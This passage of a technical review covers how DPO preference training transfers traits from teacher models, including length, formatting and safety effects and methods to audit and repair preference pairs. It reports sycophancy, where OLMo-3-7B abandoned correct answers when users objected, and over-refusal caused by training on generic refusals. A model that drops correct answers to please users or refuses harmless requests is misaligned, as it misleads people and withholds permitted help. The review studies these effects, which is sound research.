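Here θc and θr are the weights of the teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels. Any error that the two teachers share equally cancels. What remains points partly towards the correct weights, because the better teacher is closer to them, and partly in the direction of errors that the teachers do not share. The student can improve if:

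```
(αc − αr)(1 − α₀²)  >  α₀ · v
```

The values αc, αr and α₀ measure how closely the weights of the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student point in the correct direction, with 1 for a perfect model. The overlap v measures how much the teachers' unshared errors would reinforce the student's errors. If the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%, α₀ is about 0.81, αc about 0.59 and αr about 0.31. The left side is then 0.096, so v has to be below 0.12 for the student to improve. With random teacher errors and 2,000 features, v is typically about 0.02 in size, so even these weak teachers help.

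An artefact breaks the assumption that the errors are random. If the student already writes answers that are too long, and the better teacher is consistently wordier than the worse one, v can be large. The proof also concerns only accuracy. The student would still learn a difference in tone unrelated to accuracy, even though that difference would leave v small.

### Why the two sets of results differ

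The findings conflict less when compared on the same abilities. Wang and colleagues found that mixing models reduced safety but did no general harm, and safety scores also fell in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Across their four datasets, the more the general score improved, the lower the safety score was.

Geng and colleagues attribute much of the drop in safety to the prompts, which all four datasets shared and which may have contained few useful safety comparisons. Choosing responses by model size also meant that the chosen responses in the Qwen 3B pairs came from the less safe model. On tests that try to get round a model's safeguards, Qwen 3B scored 57.6 and the smaller Qwen 1.5B scored 71.1. Using a less safe model's responses cannot explain the whole drop, because Llama 3B was safer than Llama 1B on these tests, and the student trained on that pair still lost 8 points.

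Which model wrote the rejected response could also matter. In Wang and colleagues' direct pairings, DPO made the trained model's own answers less likely, including any refusals. In Geng and colleagues' main experiments, both responses came from other models, so DPO did not directly suppress the trained model's own answers. In a smaller experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers and those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Using the larger model's own answers as the chosen responses raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while using them as the rejected responses lowered it to 63.2.

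Two models from the same family probably also write more alike than GPT-4o and a small Llama model, so more of their shared style cancels out. But the same-family pairs still had a length artefact. In the best Qwen pair, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. In the smallest pair, the chosen responses averaged 777 tokens and the rejected ones 1,318. Geng and colleagues think some of the smallest models' responses were long because the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

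Finally, the training differed. Geng and colleagues corrected the loss for response length and made one pass through about 265,000 pairs, while Wang and colleagues used ordinary DPO and made three passes through 10,000. Repeating the pairs gives a model more chances to widen the margin on an easy distinction. Neither paper varies the loss, the number of passes and the source of the rejected responses separately, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

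### Traits that come with the stronger model

A stronger model can also have flaws that a general ability score does not measure, such as sycophantic agreement, where the model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces this flaw through the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose DPO data includes the 125,000 pairs written by Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B.

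The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." If asked for Australia's capital, a sycophantic model would answer "Canberra" and then switch to "Sydney". The table gives the share of correct answers that the model abandoned.

| OLMo-3-7B after | Correct answers abandoned |
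|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 32% |
| DPO on Qwen3-32B over Qwen3-0.6B only | 35% |
| The same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, so the student was learning a difference between its teachers. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did. Six other losses that contrast good and bad responses increased it at least as much as DPO.

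To test whether the teachers' sycophancy predicts the student's, the researchers generated new responses with nine models and trained 15 students on different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained about 76% of the variance in the students' rates. Larger teachers were often more capable and more sycophantic, so the students may have learned to write like larger models in general and become more sycophantic as a result.

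The training pairs themselves do not obviously reward agreement with the user. Only 4% of the full dataset consists of conversations with several turns, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 conversations. A judge model classified 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user's position. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

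Filtering did not reduce sycophancy either. The researchers removed the 60,000 pairs whose effect on the model's internal activations most closely matched the change that DPO had caused. Training on random subsets showed that about 75,000 of the Qwen pairs were enough to produce as much sycophancy as the full dataset. The trait seems to come from a slight tendency across very many pairs rather than from a small group of bad examples.

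In other datasets, selection can concentrate a trait. Logit-linear selection measures how much an instruction describing the trait raises a model's log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports using this method to choose 25,000 pairs from 740,000 in the Tulu 2.5 dataset. The pairs appeared unrelated to sycophancy, but DPO on them made five student models more sycophantic than DPO on random pairs did. On the Qwen pairs, the same method added less than 3 percentage points over a random subset, probably because the trait was already spread throughout the data.

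Using a varied pool of models reduces the problem. OLMo 3's training data also includes 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 picked from the responses of 23 models, and training on these alone caused less than half the increase in sycophancy. The researchers recommend taking the chosen and rejected responses from similarly sycophantic models. This requires knowing which trait to measure, and the experiments cover only one trait, in student models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

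## Length and formatting in the trained model, and losses that correct for them

Length is easier to measure than sycophancy, and researchers have documented DPO's effect on it in more detail. Most of their experiments use pairs labelled by people or judge models. The chosen response in these pairs tends to be slightly longer, and the trained models write longer answers. Pairs built from question datasets often have a short gold answer as the chosen response and a long model output as the rejected one. On QuALITY, training with such pairs roughly halved the length of the model's answers.

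### Small differences in the data, large ones in the output

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B on a dialogue dataset and a summary dataset. Chosen responses were on average only 5% longer than rejected ones in the dialogues and 8% longer in the summaries. The trained models still wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of β gave longer answers. On the dialogues, most of the increase in length happened in the first tenth of the first epoch.

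The role of β explains how a slight preference can grow so much. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, point out that in the exact solution from which DPO is derived, a feature that adds c to the reward multiplies the odds of a response with the feature, against the same response without it, by exp(c/β). If c is 0.5, the response with the feature wins about 62% of comparisons between otherwise equal responses, but at β = 0.1 its odds rise by a factor of about 148.

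Ferrara and colleagues tested this amplification by adding a signature to every response in UltraFeedback and simulating labellers who tended to prefer women's names. The probability that the model signed with a woman's name rose from 50% before DPO to 96% after.

They also retested the length effect on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four people. DPO lengthened the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model by 96 tokens (33%) and those of an 8-billion-parameter model by 68 tokens (22%). This confirms the direction of the 2024 result, but not the doubling.

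The trained model's preference for length may not show up on the training pairs. Park and colleagues calculated the model's implicit reward, which is β times a response's log-ratio. This reward had little or no correlation with length among responses in the dataset. Length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance when the model generated new answers.

### Why a sum over tokens depends on length

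The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the margin is too:

```
m = Σ d⁺ₜ − Σ d⁻ₜ
```

Here dₜ is the log-ratio of token t, given the tokens before it. Each response contributes one term per token, so a 50-token response contributes ten times as many terms as a 5-token response.

The direction of the drift depends on whether the chosen or the rejected response is longer. After every word, a model can either continue or produce a marker that ends the response. Raising the probability of a chosen 50-word response makes the model more likely to continue after each of the first 49 words, and lowering the probability of a rejected 5-word response makes it less likely to stop after the fifth. Both changes lengthen answers, and both reverse if the short response is the chosen one.

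Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, expect the two cases to be less symmetrical. They argue that making a long rejected response less likely does not guarantee that the short chosen one becomes more likely. The probability could go to other long answers, so short gold answers may not teach the model to write short answers.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction called SamPO. It uses every token in the shorter response and an equal number of randomly chosen tokens from the longer one.

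Suppose the chosen response is "It is Canberra, not Sydney" and the rejected one is a 50-word reply that names Sydney. We count each word as one token and ignore the end marker. In the first case below, training has raised the log-probability of every chosen token and lowered that of every rejected token, each by 0.1. In the second case, it has lowered every token in both responses by 0.1, so the model has learned nothing about which answer is right. In both cases, β is 0.1.

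| | Plain DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens counted, chosen and rejected | 5 and 50 | 5 and 5 |
| Case 1: chosen sum | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Case 1: rejected sum | −5.0 | −0.5 |
| Case 1: margin | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Case 1: loss | 0.455 | 0.644 |
| Case 2: margin | 4.5 | 0 |
| Case 2: loss | 0.493 | 0.693 |

In the first case, the rejected response accounts for 91% of the margin under plain DPO and half of it under SamPO. The second case is more worrying because plain DPO can achieve most of the same reduction in loss by making all the text in both responses less likely. Under SamPO, a uniform fall in likelihood leaves the loss at its starting value of 0.693.

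Lu and colleagues instead argue that DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter. That is true if the log-ratios of both responses are rising, but if both are falling, as often happens in DPO, the bias reverses.

### Training only on long or only on short chosen responses

To test the effect of length, Lu and colleagues took two subsets of about 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one where the chosen response was always longer than the rejected one and one where it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each subset and on the full dataset. The table gives the average score of each trained model on five tests of mathematics, instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness.

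| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.69 | 49.69 |
| Chosen always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 |
| Chosen always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 |
| Full dataset | 51.97 | 52.81 |

Plain DPO damaged the model when trained on the subset with short chosen responses. About two thirds of the drop in performance came from IFEval, where the score fell from 37.17 to 6.00. Pairs of short gold answers and long model outputs have the same length imbalance, so training on them could cause similar damage.

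SamPO prevented nearly all of the damage but did not raise the model above its starting score, so training on the short-chosen pairs produced almost no gain on these tests. The subsets may also differ in more than length, because selecting pairs by length could have selected different kinds of request, such as ones where the longer response rambled or ignored an instruction to be brief.

### Four other corrections

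Researchers have also proposed a length penalty, two ways of averaging over tokens, and a discount on the extra tokens of the longer response:

```
length penalty:          β·m + λ·(|y⁺| − |y⁻|)
length-normalised DPO:   β·(d⁺/|y⁺| − d⁻/|y⁻|)
SimPO:                   β·(log π(y⁺|x)/|y⁺| − log π(y⁻|x)/|y⁻|) − γ
LD-DPO:                  log π̂(y|x) = Σ(t ≤ n) log pₜ + α · Σ(t > n) log pₜ
```

|y| is the number of tokens in a response, d⁺ and d⁻ are the log-ratios of the whole responses, pₜ is the probability of token t, and n is the length of the shorter response. The first three expressions replace β·m in the DPO loss. The last replaces the log-probability of each response.

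The length penalty comes from Park and colleagues, who subtract λ|y| from the reward the model should maximise. After the same rearrangement as in DPO, the penalty appears in the loss with a plus sign. It changes how strongly each pair counts. With λ = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 45 tokens longer starts with a weight of σ(−0.45) = 0.39 instead of 0.5, and one whose chosen response is 45 tokens shorter starts with 0.61.

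For short gold answers, the usual penalty therefore makes the bias worse, because it gives extra weight to pairs that already push the model towards short answers. A builder would need a negative λ, but even then the penalty changes only the size of a pair's update, not its direction. If every gold answer is short, a negative λ slows the learning of both correctness and brevity.

Park and colleagues kept answers much closer to their original length on their own data, where chosen responses were longer. GPT-4 compared the penalised models with ordinary DPO models that wrote answers of similar length, and the penalised models won up to 20% more often on dialogues and 15% more often on summaries.

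Length-normalised DPO averages the log-ratio over tokens instead of summing it. In the worked example, the normalised difference is 0.2 in the first case and 0 in the second. SimPO also averages over tokens, but it has no reference policy and requires the chosen response to beat the rejected one by at least a fixed amount, γ. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, compared the best of many runs of each method on Phi-3 Medium. Length-normalised DPO gave answers 15.9% shorter than DPO's, and SimPO gave answers 22.9% shorter. A reward model scored both at least as highly as DPO's.

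LD-DPO, Liu and colleagues' method, leaves the log-probabilities of the longer response's tokens unchanged up to the length of the shorter response and multiplies the rest by α. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting α = 0 ignores the extra tokens. If the same weighting is applied to the reference policy, the margin in the first case of the worked example is 3.25 at α = 0.5, between SamPO's 1.0 and ordinary DPO's 5.5. The best α for three chat models was between 0.3 and 0.6. Ignoring the extra tokens worked less well, which suggests that some of them carried useful information.

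### What the corrections do to length

The table gives the average number of tokens in each model's answers. In all the training data here, the chosen responses tend to be longer than the rejected ones. The length-penalty column uses the method from Park and colleagues.

| Experiment and model | Before | DPO | Length penalty | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 289 | 385 | 311 | – | 421 | – |
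| Ferrara and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 378 | 317 | – | 383 | – |
| Lu and colleagues, Tulu2-13B | 262 | 372 | 250 | 336 | 339 | – |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 421 | 422 | 377 | 375 | 375 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 326 | 393 | 318 | 374 | 368 | 308 |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B base | 167 | 235 | 155 | 194 | 200 | 144 |

The length penalty and LD-DPO shortened answers most reliably. SamPO was less consistent, producing shorter answers than DPO in the 2024 experiments on UltraFeedback but longer ones in the 2026 retest, clearly so for the smaller model. Even in the original paper, SamPO's summaries were longer than DPO's, averaging 70 tokens compared with 54. The DPO baseline also varies, since DPO lengthened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers in one UltraFeedback experiment but left their length unchanged in another.

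SamPO could lengthen answers because of how it samples the end marker. When the chosen response has 50 tokens and the rejected one has 5, SamPO always counts the rejected response's end marker but counts the chosen response's only a tenth of the time. Training therefore discourages the model from stopping early more than it encourages it to stop after a longer answer. If the chosen responses were shorter than the rejected ones, the imbalance would favour short answers. That would fit the result on QuALITY, where a correction that counted equal numbers of tokens cut the answers to 2 words. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

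SimPO can also shorten answers too much. When Lu and colleagues used it to train Pythia-2.8B on dialogues, the model's answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 after DPO. Where the dataset's preferred response was "I'll give you the links", the model wrote only "Sure!"

More recent work has found that the length penalty can correct too little or too much. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), the penalty shortened answers only slightly when DPO ran for several rounds on fresh samples. Ferrara and colleagues found that it overcorrected. They tested how well each model's implicit reward predicted people's choices on pairs with very different lengths and on pairs with similar lengths. Ordinary DPO did better on the pairs with very different lengths, as expected from a model that relies on length. The model trained with the penalty did worse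 on those pairs, which suggests that it had begun to prefer short responses.

Their own method, BA-DPO, learns the size of the correction during training:

```
β·m + θ·(a⁺ − a⁻)
```

Here a is 1 if the response has a feature the builder declared, such as being at least 1.5 times as long as the other response, and 0 otherwise. θ is an estimate of how much the labellers favour that feature. BA-DPO removed about half the length that DPO had added on MultiPref.

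The builder cannot tell from the labels alone whether people value a feature or are biased towards it, and so has to decide. In a question dataset, the gold answer may also be the shorter response in every pair, whereas human labels are rarely so uniform. θ can then grow without limit, as Ferrara and colleagues note for a labeller who always picks the response with the feature. As θ grows, the weight on each pair shrinks towards zero, and the model stops learning from them. BA-DPO therefore needs some questions where the gold answer is the longer response.

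### Mathematics and code

In *Every FLOP Counts*, the Ling Team (2025) tried a length correction while developing two large models at Ant Group. It shortened the models' answers, but ordinary DPO performed better, particularly on mathematics and code. The team suspects that hard problems need long solutions and that the correction weakened the training signal from them.

The report gives no scores for this comparison, and other results are mixed. Lu and colleagues found that Tulu2-13B scored 43.4% on GSM8K with DPO, 40.7% with the length penalty, 41.6% with SamPO and 29.6% with SimPO. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length penalty and SamPO did slightly better than DPO. When people marked a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to logic and mathematics questions, the model scored 83.6% with SamPO and 73.3% with DPO.

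These results fit the idea that length is sometimes part of the skill being trained. If the gold answers are worked solutions and the rejected responses are guesses without working, a length correction could weaken the training signal for showing the steps.

### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting can bias the labels before training begins. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) collected responses with a certain kind of formatting and made a second version of each with only that formatting removed. A judge with no formatting bias would prefer each version about half the time. The table shows how often three models preferred the formatted version.

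| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| Zephyr-7B (trained with DPO on UltraFeedback) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% |

In existing preference data, people also favoured bold text and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did, but unlike GPT-4 they did not favour emojis. Zephyr favoured none of the three, although it was trained on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labelled. Zhang and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback has weaker formatting biases because GPT-4 scored qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately.

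Very few biased pairs are enough to change a reward model's preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data without lists, and it preferred the version with a list 51% of the time. After they added pairs that favoured lists, making up 0.7% of the data, this rose to 77.5%. Adding the same share of pairs that favoured bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

They then used four reward models to label Llama-3-8B-Instruct's own responses for DPO. The model already used bold text and lists often, and it used them more after training on labels from any of the four, including the reward model whose own training data contained neither. In a separate experiment, they compared ordinary DPO with an online version that samples new responses in each round. One online round on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO on 60,000, and later rounds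 added more.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives examples of the same drift in Gemma 2 and Llama 3. After DPO with labels from an ordinary reward model, their responses were longer and had more bold text and paragraph breaks. Labels from a corrected reward model largely prevented these changes.

The human labels in MultiPref had a much smaller effect on formatting, although they favoured Markdown, the markup that produces bold text and lists, about as strongly as they favoured length. Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO raised the share of answers with Markdown from 58% to 62% in the smaller model, which is within the variation between runs, and hardly at all in the larger one. These shares are adjusted for length, so they exclude any formatting that appeared only because the answers were longer. Zhang and colleagues did not make this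 adjustment, so part of the increase they found could come from length. DPO can still amplify formatting strongly when the pairs isolate it. In one case, a single extra bold heading in the chosen responses led a model to write 81 bold headings.

Correcting only for length can also move the bias to formatting. When Ferrara and colleagues used the length penalty at its published strength of 0.02, the smaller model's answers shrank to 138 tokens, but 70% of them contained Markdown.

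### Training on the formatting tokens alone

After ordinary DPO, the Ling Team's models sometimes ignored formatting instructions. To teach formatting without changing the models' reasoning, the team built pairs in which both responses contained the same reasoning and differed only in formatting, then calculated the loss only on the formatting tokens.

For example, the chosen response might end with "\*\*Canberra\*\*" and the rejected one with "Canberra:", after the same explanation. Without a mask, DPO could also update any shared words after the first difference by unequal amounts in the two responses. The mask gives these words a weight of zero, so DPO does not directly penalise sound reasoning in the rejected response. The formatting update can still affect the reasoning indirectly, because both depend on the same parameters.

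The table gives scores on tests that take formatting requirements into account.

| Training | GaoKao exam | Chinese middle-school exam | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.65 | 59.41 | 78.98 | 44.30 |
| DPO | 57.14 | 70.30 | 80.16 | 43.41 |
| DPO, then formatting pairs | 63.74 | 73.27 | 80.62 | 44.89 |

The gains range from half a point on MATH to almost 7 points on the GaoKao, China's university entrance exam. They probably come mostly from answers that were already right but badly laid out. The comparison has no run without the mask, so it does not show how much the mask contributed.

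A builder who wants to teach facts could use the opposite mask, leaving out the asterisks and counting the city's name. This would work only for formatting that consists of separate tokens. A mask cannot remove tone, because tone is spread across the words that state the answer.

### Protecting the useful parts of a rejected response

A wrong answer often contains correct facts and sound steps, and DPO penalises these along with the error. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, reduce the penalty on tokens whose suppression would also make good responses less likely. They give each rejected token a weight before training begins:

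```
sₜ = max(gₜ·g_pair, gₜ·g_all)
wₜ = σ(−sₜ / max|s|)
```

Here gₜ is the gradient of the rejected token's log-probability. g_pair is the corresponding gradient for the chosen response, adjusted so that a few surprising words do not dominate it, and g_all is the average of g_pair over the dataset. If gₜ points in the same direction as either of them, sₜ is large and the token gets a low weight. Dividing by the largest score in the response keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73. Each weight multiplies its token's log-ratio in the sum over the rejected response.

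In the rejected response "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the first five words should get low weights and "Sydney" a higher one. As a side effect, the first five words no longer cancel against the same words in the chosen response, where they count in full. Training therefore makes the opening words more likely, which could help the correct sentence keep its probability but also teaches the model to answer in that form.

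Dutulescu and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B on 209,000 pairs. The model averaged 41.99% over 11 tests after training with GAW-PO, 41.02% after DPO, and 39.86% before either. Most of GAW-PO's advantage came from one reasoning test and one coding test. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.8%, below both DPO (33.3%) and the original model (31.5%).

The difference was much larger at low β. DPO did best at β = 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002, where GAW-PO reached its highest average, 47.82%. Random or uniform weights with the same mean did worse than the gradient-based ones, so a weaker overall penalty does not explain the whole gain. Calculating the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for a training run, but they can be reused for every run on that dataset.

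All 11 tests measure accuracy, so they do not show whether GAW-PO affects length or formatting. The weights alone cannot balance a pair with very different lengths. A 50-token rejected response would still count as 13 to 37 tokens, compared with 5 for the chosen one.

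## Testing and repairing a set of pairs

Dataset builders can check the pairs for artefacts before running DPO, while the pairs are still easy to change. Starting with the simplest test makes sense because a word count can reveal a problem that would take much longer to find by training a classifier.

### Length alone

Suppose a builder has 1,000 preference pairs, each from a different question, and the chosen response is the longer one in 720 of them. The rule "prefer the longer response" is right 72% of the time. If length were unrelated to the label, the rule would be right about half the time, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so 72% is about 14 standard errors above chance. With only 50 pairs, it would be about 3 standard errors above. Several pairs from one question give weaker evidence than the same number from different questions, because they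 share a chosen response.

The builder can balance the set by keeping all 280 pairs in which the chosen response is shorter and 280 of the other 720. This discards 440 pairs, and the length rule then scores 50%.

This balances how often the chosen response is longer, but the first DPO step depends on the average length difference. Suppose the chosen response is 40 tokens longer in each of the 720 pairs and 10 tokens shorter in each of the 280. On average, it is 26 tokens longer before balancing and 15 tokens longer afterwards. To remove the remaining difference, the builder could match each of the 280 pairs with one that has a similar length difference in the other direction. If there are too few such pairs, the builder could instead keep all 1,000 and weight each of the 720 at about 0.1, which brings the weighted average to zero but discards most of what the model could learn about content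 from those pairs.

Both repairs, like the pruning of TruthfulQA, need some pairs that lack the usual cue, so neither works if the gold answer is shorter in every pair.

### Wording, the missing question and the author

The next test is a classifier that uses several surface features, such as the six that Namjoo and colleagues measured, plus counts of bold phrases and list items. For each pair, the builder subtracts the rejected response's features from the chosen one's and fits a logistic regression to the differences. The regression must have no constant term, because a constant alone can label every example correctly if they are all "chosen minus rejected". The builder must also keep pairs from the same question together when splitting the data for training and testing. The fitted weights show which cues the classifier relies on.

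A small language model can detect cues that the builder did not think to count. The builder fine-tunes one copy to identify chosen responses without the question, scoring each response separately as DPO does, and a second copy with the question included. If the first copy orders 85% of new pairs correctly and the second 87%, the question adds very little. High accuracy without the question can still come from knowledge, so the builder should read some of the pairs before concluding that the wording is the cause.

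The last test before training concerns authorship. The builder counts how often each source supplied the chosen response, then trains a classifier to tell the sources apart. This classifier should see only right answers, or only wrong ones, so that correctness can't help it. Let q be the share of pairs in which the main source wrote the chosen response, and a the share in which the classifier correctly picks out that source's response. If a is the same whichever response is chosen, preferring the main source gives the right label this often:

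```
q·a + (1 − q)·(1 − a)
```

In the earlier example of a strong and a weak model, the strong one wrote the chosen response in 93% of the pairs kept. If a classifier identifies the strong model's style 90% of the time (a = 90%), the rule is right for 84% of pairs. If the two models write so alike that a is 50%, the rule is right half the time, no matter how often the strong model wrote the chosen response.

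### How much of a reward survives without the prompt

Researchers have also removed the question from the input to reward models that were already trained. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write 16 solutions to each mathematics problem and a reward model pick the best one. The table gives the percentage of selected solutions that were correct.

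| Selection | MATH500 | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model | 83.2 | 95.7 | 41.2 | 37.5 | 64.4 |
| Reward model sees the question | 85.4 | 96.9 | 45.0 | 38.6 | 66.5 |
| Reward model sees only the solution | 86.0 | 96.1 | 45.3 | 37.1 | 66.1 |

About four fifths of the gain from the reward model remained when it was not shown the question, or about half when it chose from only four solutions. These gains are small even with the question, and on Minerva Math the reward model without the question did slightly worse than no selection.

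Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores mainly reflect whether a solution is coherent. But deleting the question changed the scores less than replacing it with another problem or altering its numbers, so the reward model did use the question when it had one. A worked solution also tends to repeat the problem's numbers, so a reader can reconstruct much of the question and catch many errors without seeing it. A one-word answer such as "Canberra" gives a reader far less information for doing either.

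Ordinary training does not prevent a reward model from ignoring the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that the reward gap between chosen and rejected responses can grow just because the model has learned to tell them apart without using the prompt. They split the reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that also depends on the prompt, and use the first part to decide which pairs to prioritise in training.

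Some newer tests change the prompt instead of deleting it. *RMGAP* (2026) takes four responses in different styles and writes a prompt to suit each one. For example, it matches a terse, formal definition of armed robbery to a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one to a prompt about a safety workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would score the same response highest every time, so it could not be right for all four prompts. Two recent reward models with 8 billion parameters scored 68% and 70% on *RMGAP*. *Poolwise* (2026) scores each response under its own prompt, a generic instruction, random prompts, similar prompts and rewordings of the original.

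A builder can apply the same idea to a model trained with DPO by changing the question and recalculating the margin. If the margin between "Canberra" and "Sydney" stays about as large when the question asks for the boiling point of water, the model has probably learned to prefer one response regardless of the question.

### Reversing the cues after training

A held-out sample from the same dataset contains the same artefacts as the training pairs, so a model that has learned a shortcut will do well on it. The final test therefore needs new pairs in which following the shortcut would lead the model to prefer the worse response.

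The fairest test of whether a model favours long answers uses two pairs for each question, one with a short right answer and a long wrong one, and the other with a long right answer and a short wrong one. Both pairs must contain the same facts, so that a difference in accuracy can only come from the writing. The builder should test the model before and after DPO, because the model may have preferred long answers from the start. With 300 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a strong length shortcut.

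*DynaCF* (2026) describes a related check for reward models. It rewrites only the surface of the chosen response, for instance by removing formatting or making it less wordy, and leaves the prompt and the rejected response unchanged. If the reward model now prefers the rejected response, its original preference depended on the surface. The check also measures how far the margin moved, which can reveal this dependence even in pairs whose order did not change.

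### What a passed audit leaves open

A set of pairs can pass the length test and still contain a length cue. Suppose half the pairs are mathematics problems, where the chosen response is longer 70% of the time, and half are trivia questions, where it is longer 30% of the time. The overall rate is 50%, but a model that recognises the topic can use length to order 70% of the pairs correctly. Running each test on each topic separately would reveal the cue.

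A logistic regression that uses only surface features would also miss leakage, because it has no measure of quality with which length could correlate.

Small differences may matter even when they are hard to detect, as with the slightly longer chosen responses in Park and colleagues' dialogues and the pairs that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. A classifier score of 50% shows only that this particular classifier found no cue with the data it had.

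The audit also does not check whether the labels are correct. Randomly assigned labels would produce a reassuring score near 50% on every test.

### One template and one author

The most direct repair is to use the same template for both responses and, for longer answers, the same author. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the safety training of Index-1.9B, a small language model from the Chinese video platform Bilibili. It compares two sources of chosen responses to unsafe requests: refusals written by people, and responses from the model itself with a system prompt telling it to refuse. In both cases, the rejected response was the model's ordinary answer.

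Li and colleagues adopted the model's own refusals because the human-written ones were very unlikely under the model, and training towards them made it refuse too often and forget other abilities. They don't give refusal rates, so the size of these effects is unclear.

Their example suggests that the two kinds of refusal also differ in how specific they are to the request. The prompt asks how to create a harmful computer virus. The human-written response is an apology and an invitation to ask something else, which would fit any request, including a harmless one, whereas the model's own refusal mentions computer viruses. Training on the generic apology could therefore make the model refuse more often in general, even if the apology matched the model's style perfectly.

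For a question dataset, the builder could give the model the gold answer and ask it to reply in its own words, then do the same with a wrong answer. Someone still has to check the results, because the model may correct the wrong answer or express doubt. The instruction may also leave traces, as opposing instructions did in *ICON²*. Repeating the whole audit after rewriting is worthwhile, because fixing length or formatting alone can leave other cues in place.

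### Making a rejected response right for another prompt

A response can be wrong for one prompt and right for another. If a user asks for exactly two bullet points and the model writes three good ones, the response is wrong, though it would suit a user who asked for three. In DPO, this response normally appears only as a rejected one, so training may make the model less likely to write it even when it is appropriate.

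Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, add a second pair for answers that fail their prompt. The forward pair has the original prompt, with a corrected answer as the chosen response and the failed one as the rejected response. The reverse pair has a new prompt that the failed answer satisfies, and swaps the labels. A rule that ignores the prompt, such as "prefer the shorter response", gets exactly one of the two pairs right.

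They started with 2,000 prompts that contained checkable instructions and sampled three answers to each from Qwen3-4B. Of the 6,000 answers, 3,420 met some of the instructions but not all. Qwen then corrected its own answers using hints from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which produced 1,443 usable forward pairs. Gemini also wrote new prompts for failed answers that were truthful, safe and complete, and 282 of the 316 candidate reverse pairs passed a final check.

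The table shows how often the trained models ranked the two responses correctly on 146 held-out examples, first under the original prompt and then under the new one. Every run after the first added 282 pairs to the forward pairs. The third run used reverse prompts made mechanically, by changing the instructions that the answer had broken.

| Training pairs | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
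| Forward pairs only | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Plus 282 duplicated forward pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Plus 282 mechanical reverse pairs | 95.9% | 32.9% |
| Plus 282 reverse pairs with Gemini's prompts | 100.0% | 62.3% |

After ordinary DPO, the model preferred the corrected answer almost every time, even when the other answer was the right one for the prompt. The reverse pairs greatly reduced this, but 62.3% is far from reliable, and the average margin under the new prompt was barely above zero. Only 282 of the 1,443 failed answers had a reverse pair, so a model that always preferred the corrected answer would still order 84% of the training pairs correctly.

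The labels look sound. In a blind check, the majority of three annotators agreed with the reversed preference on 99% of 200 held-out examples. Results were similar on 151 examples that a different model, Kimi K2.6, wrote and checked.

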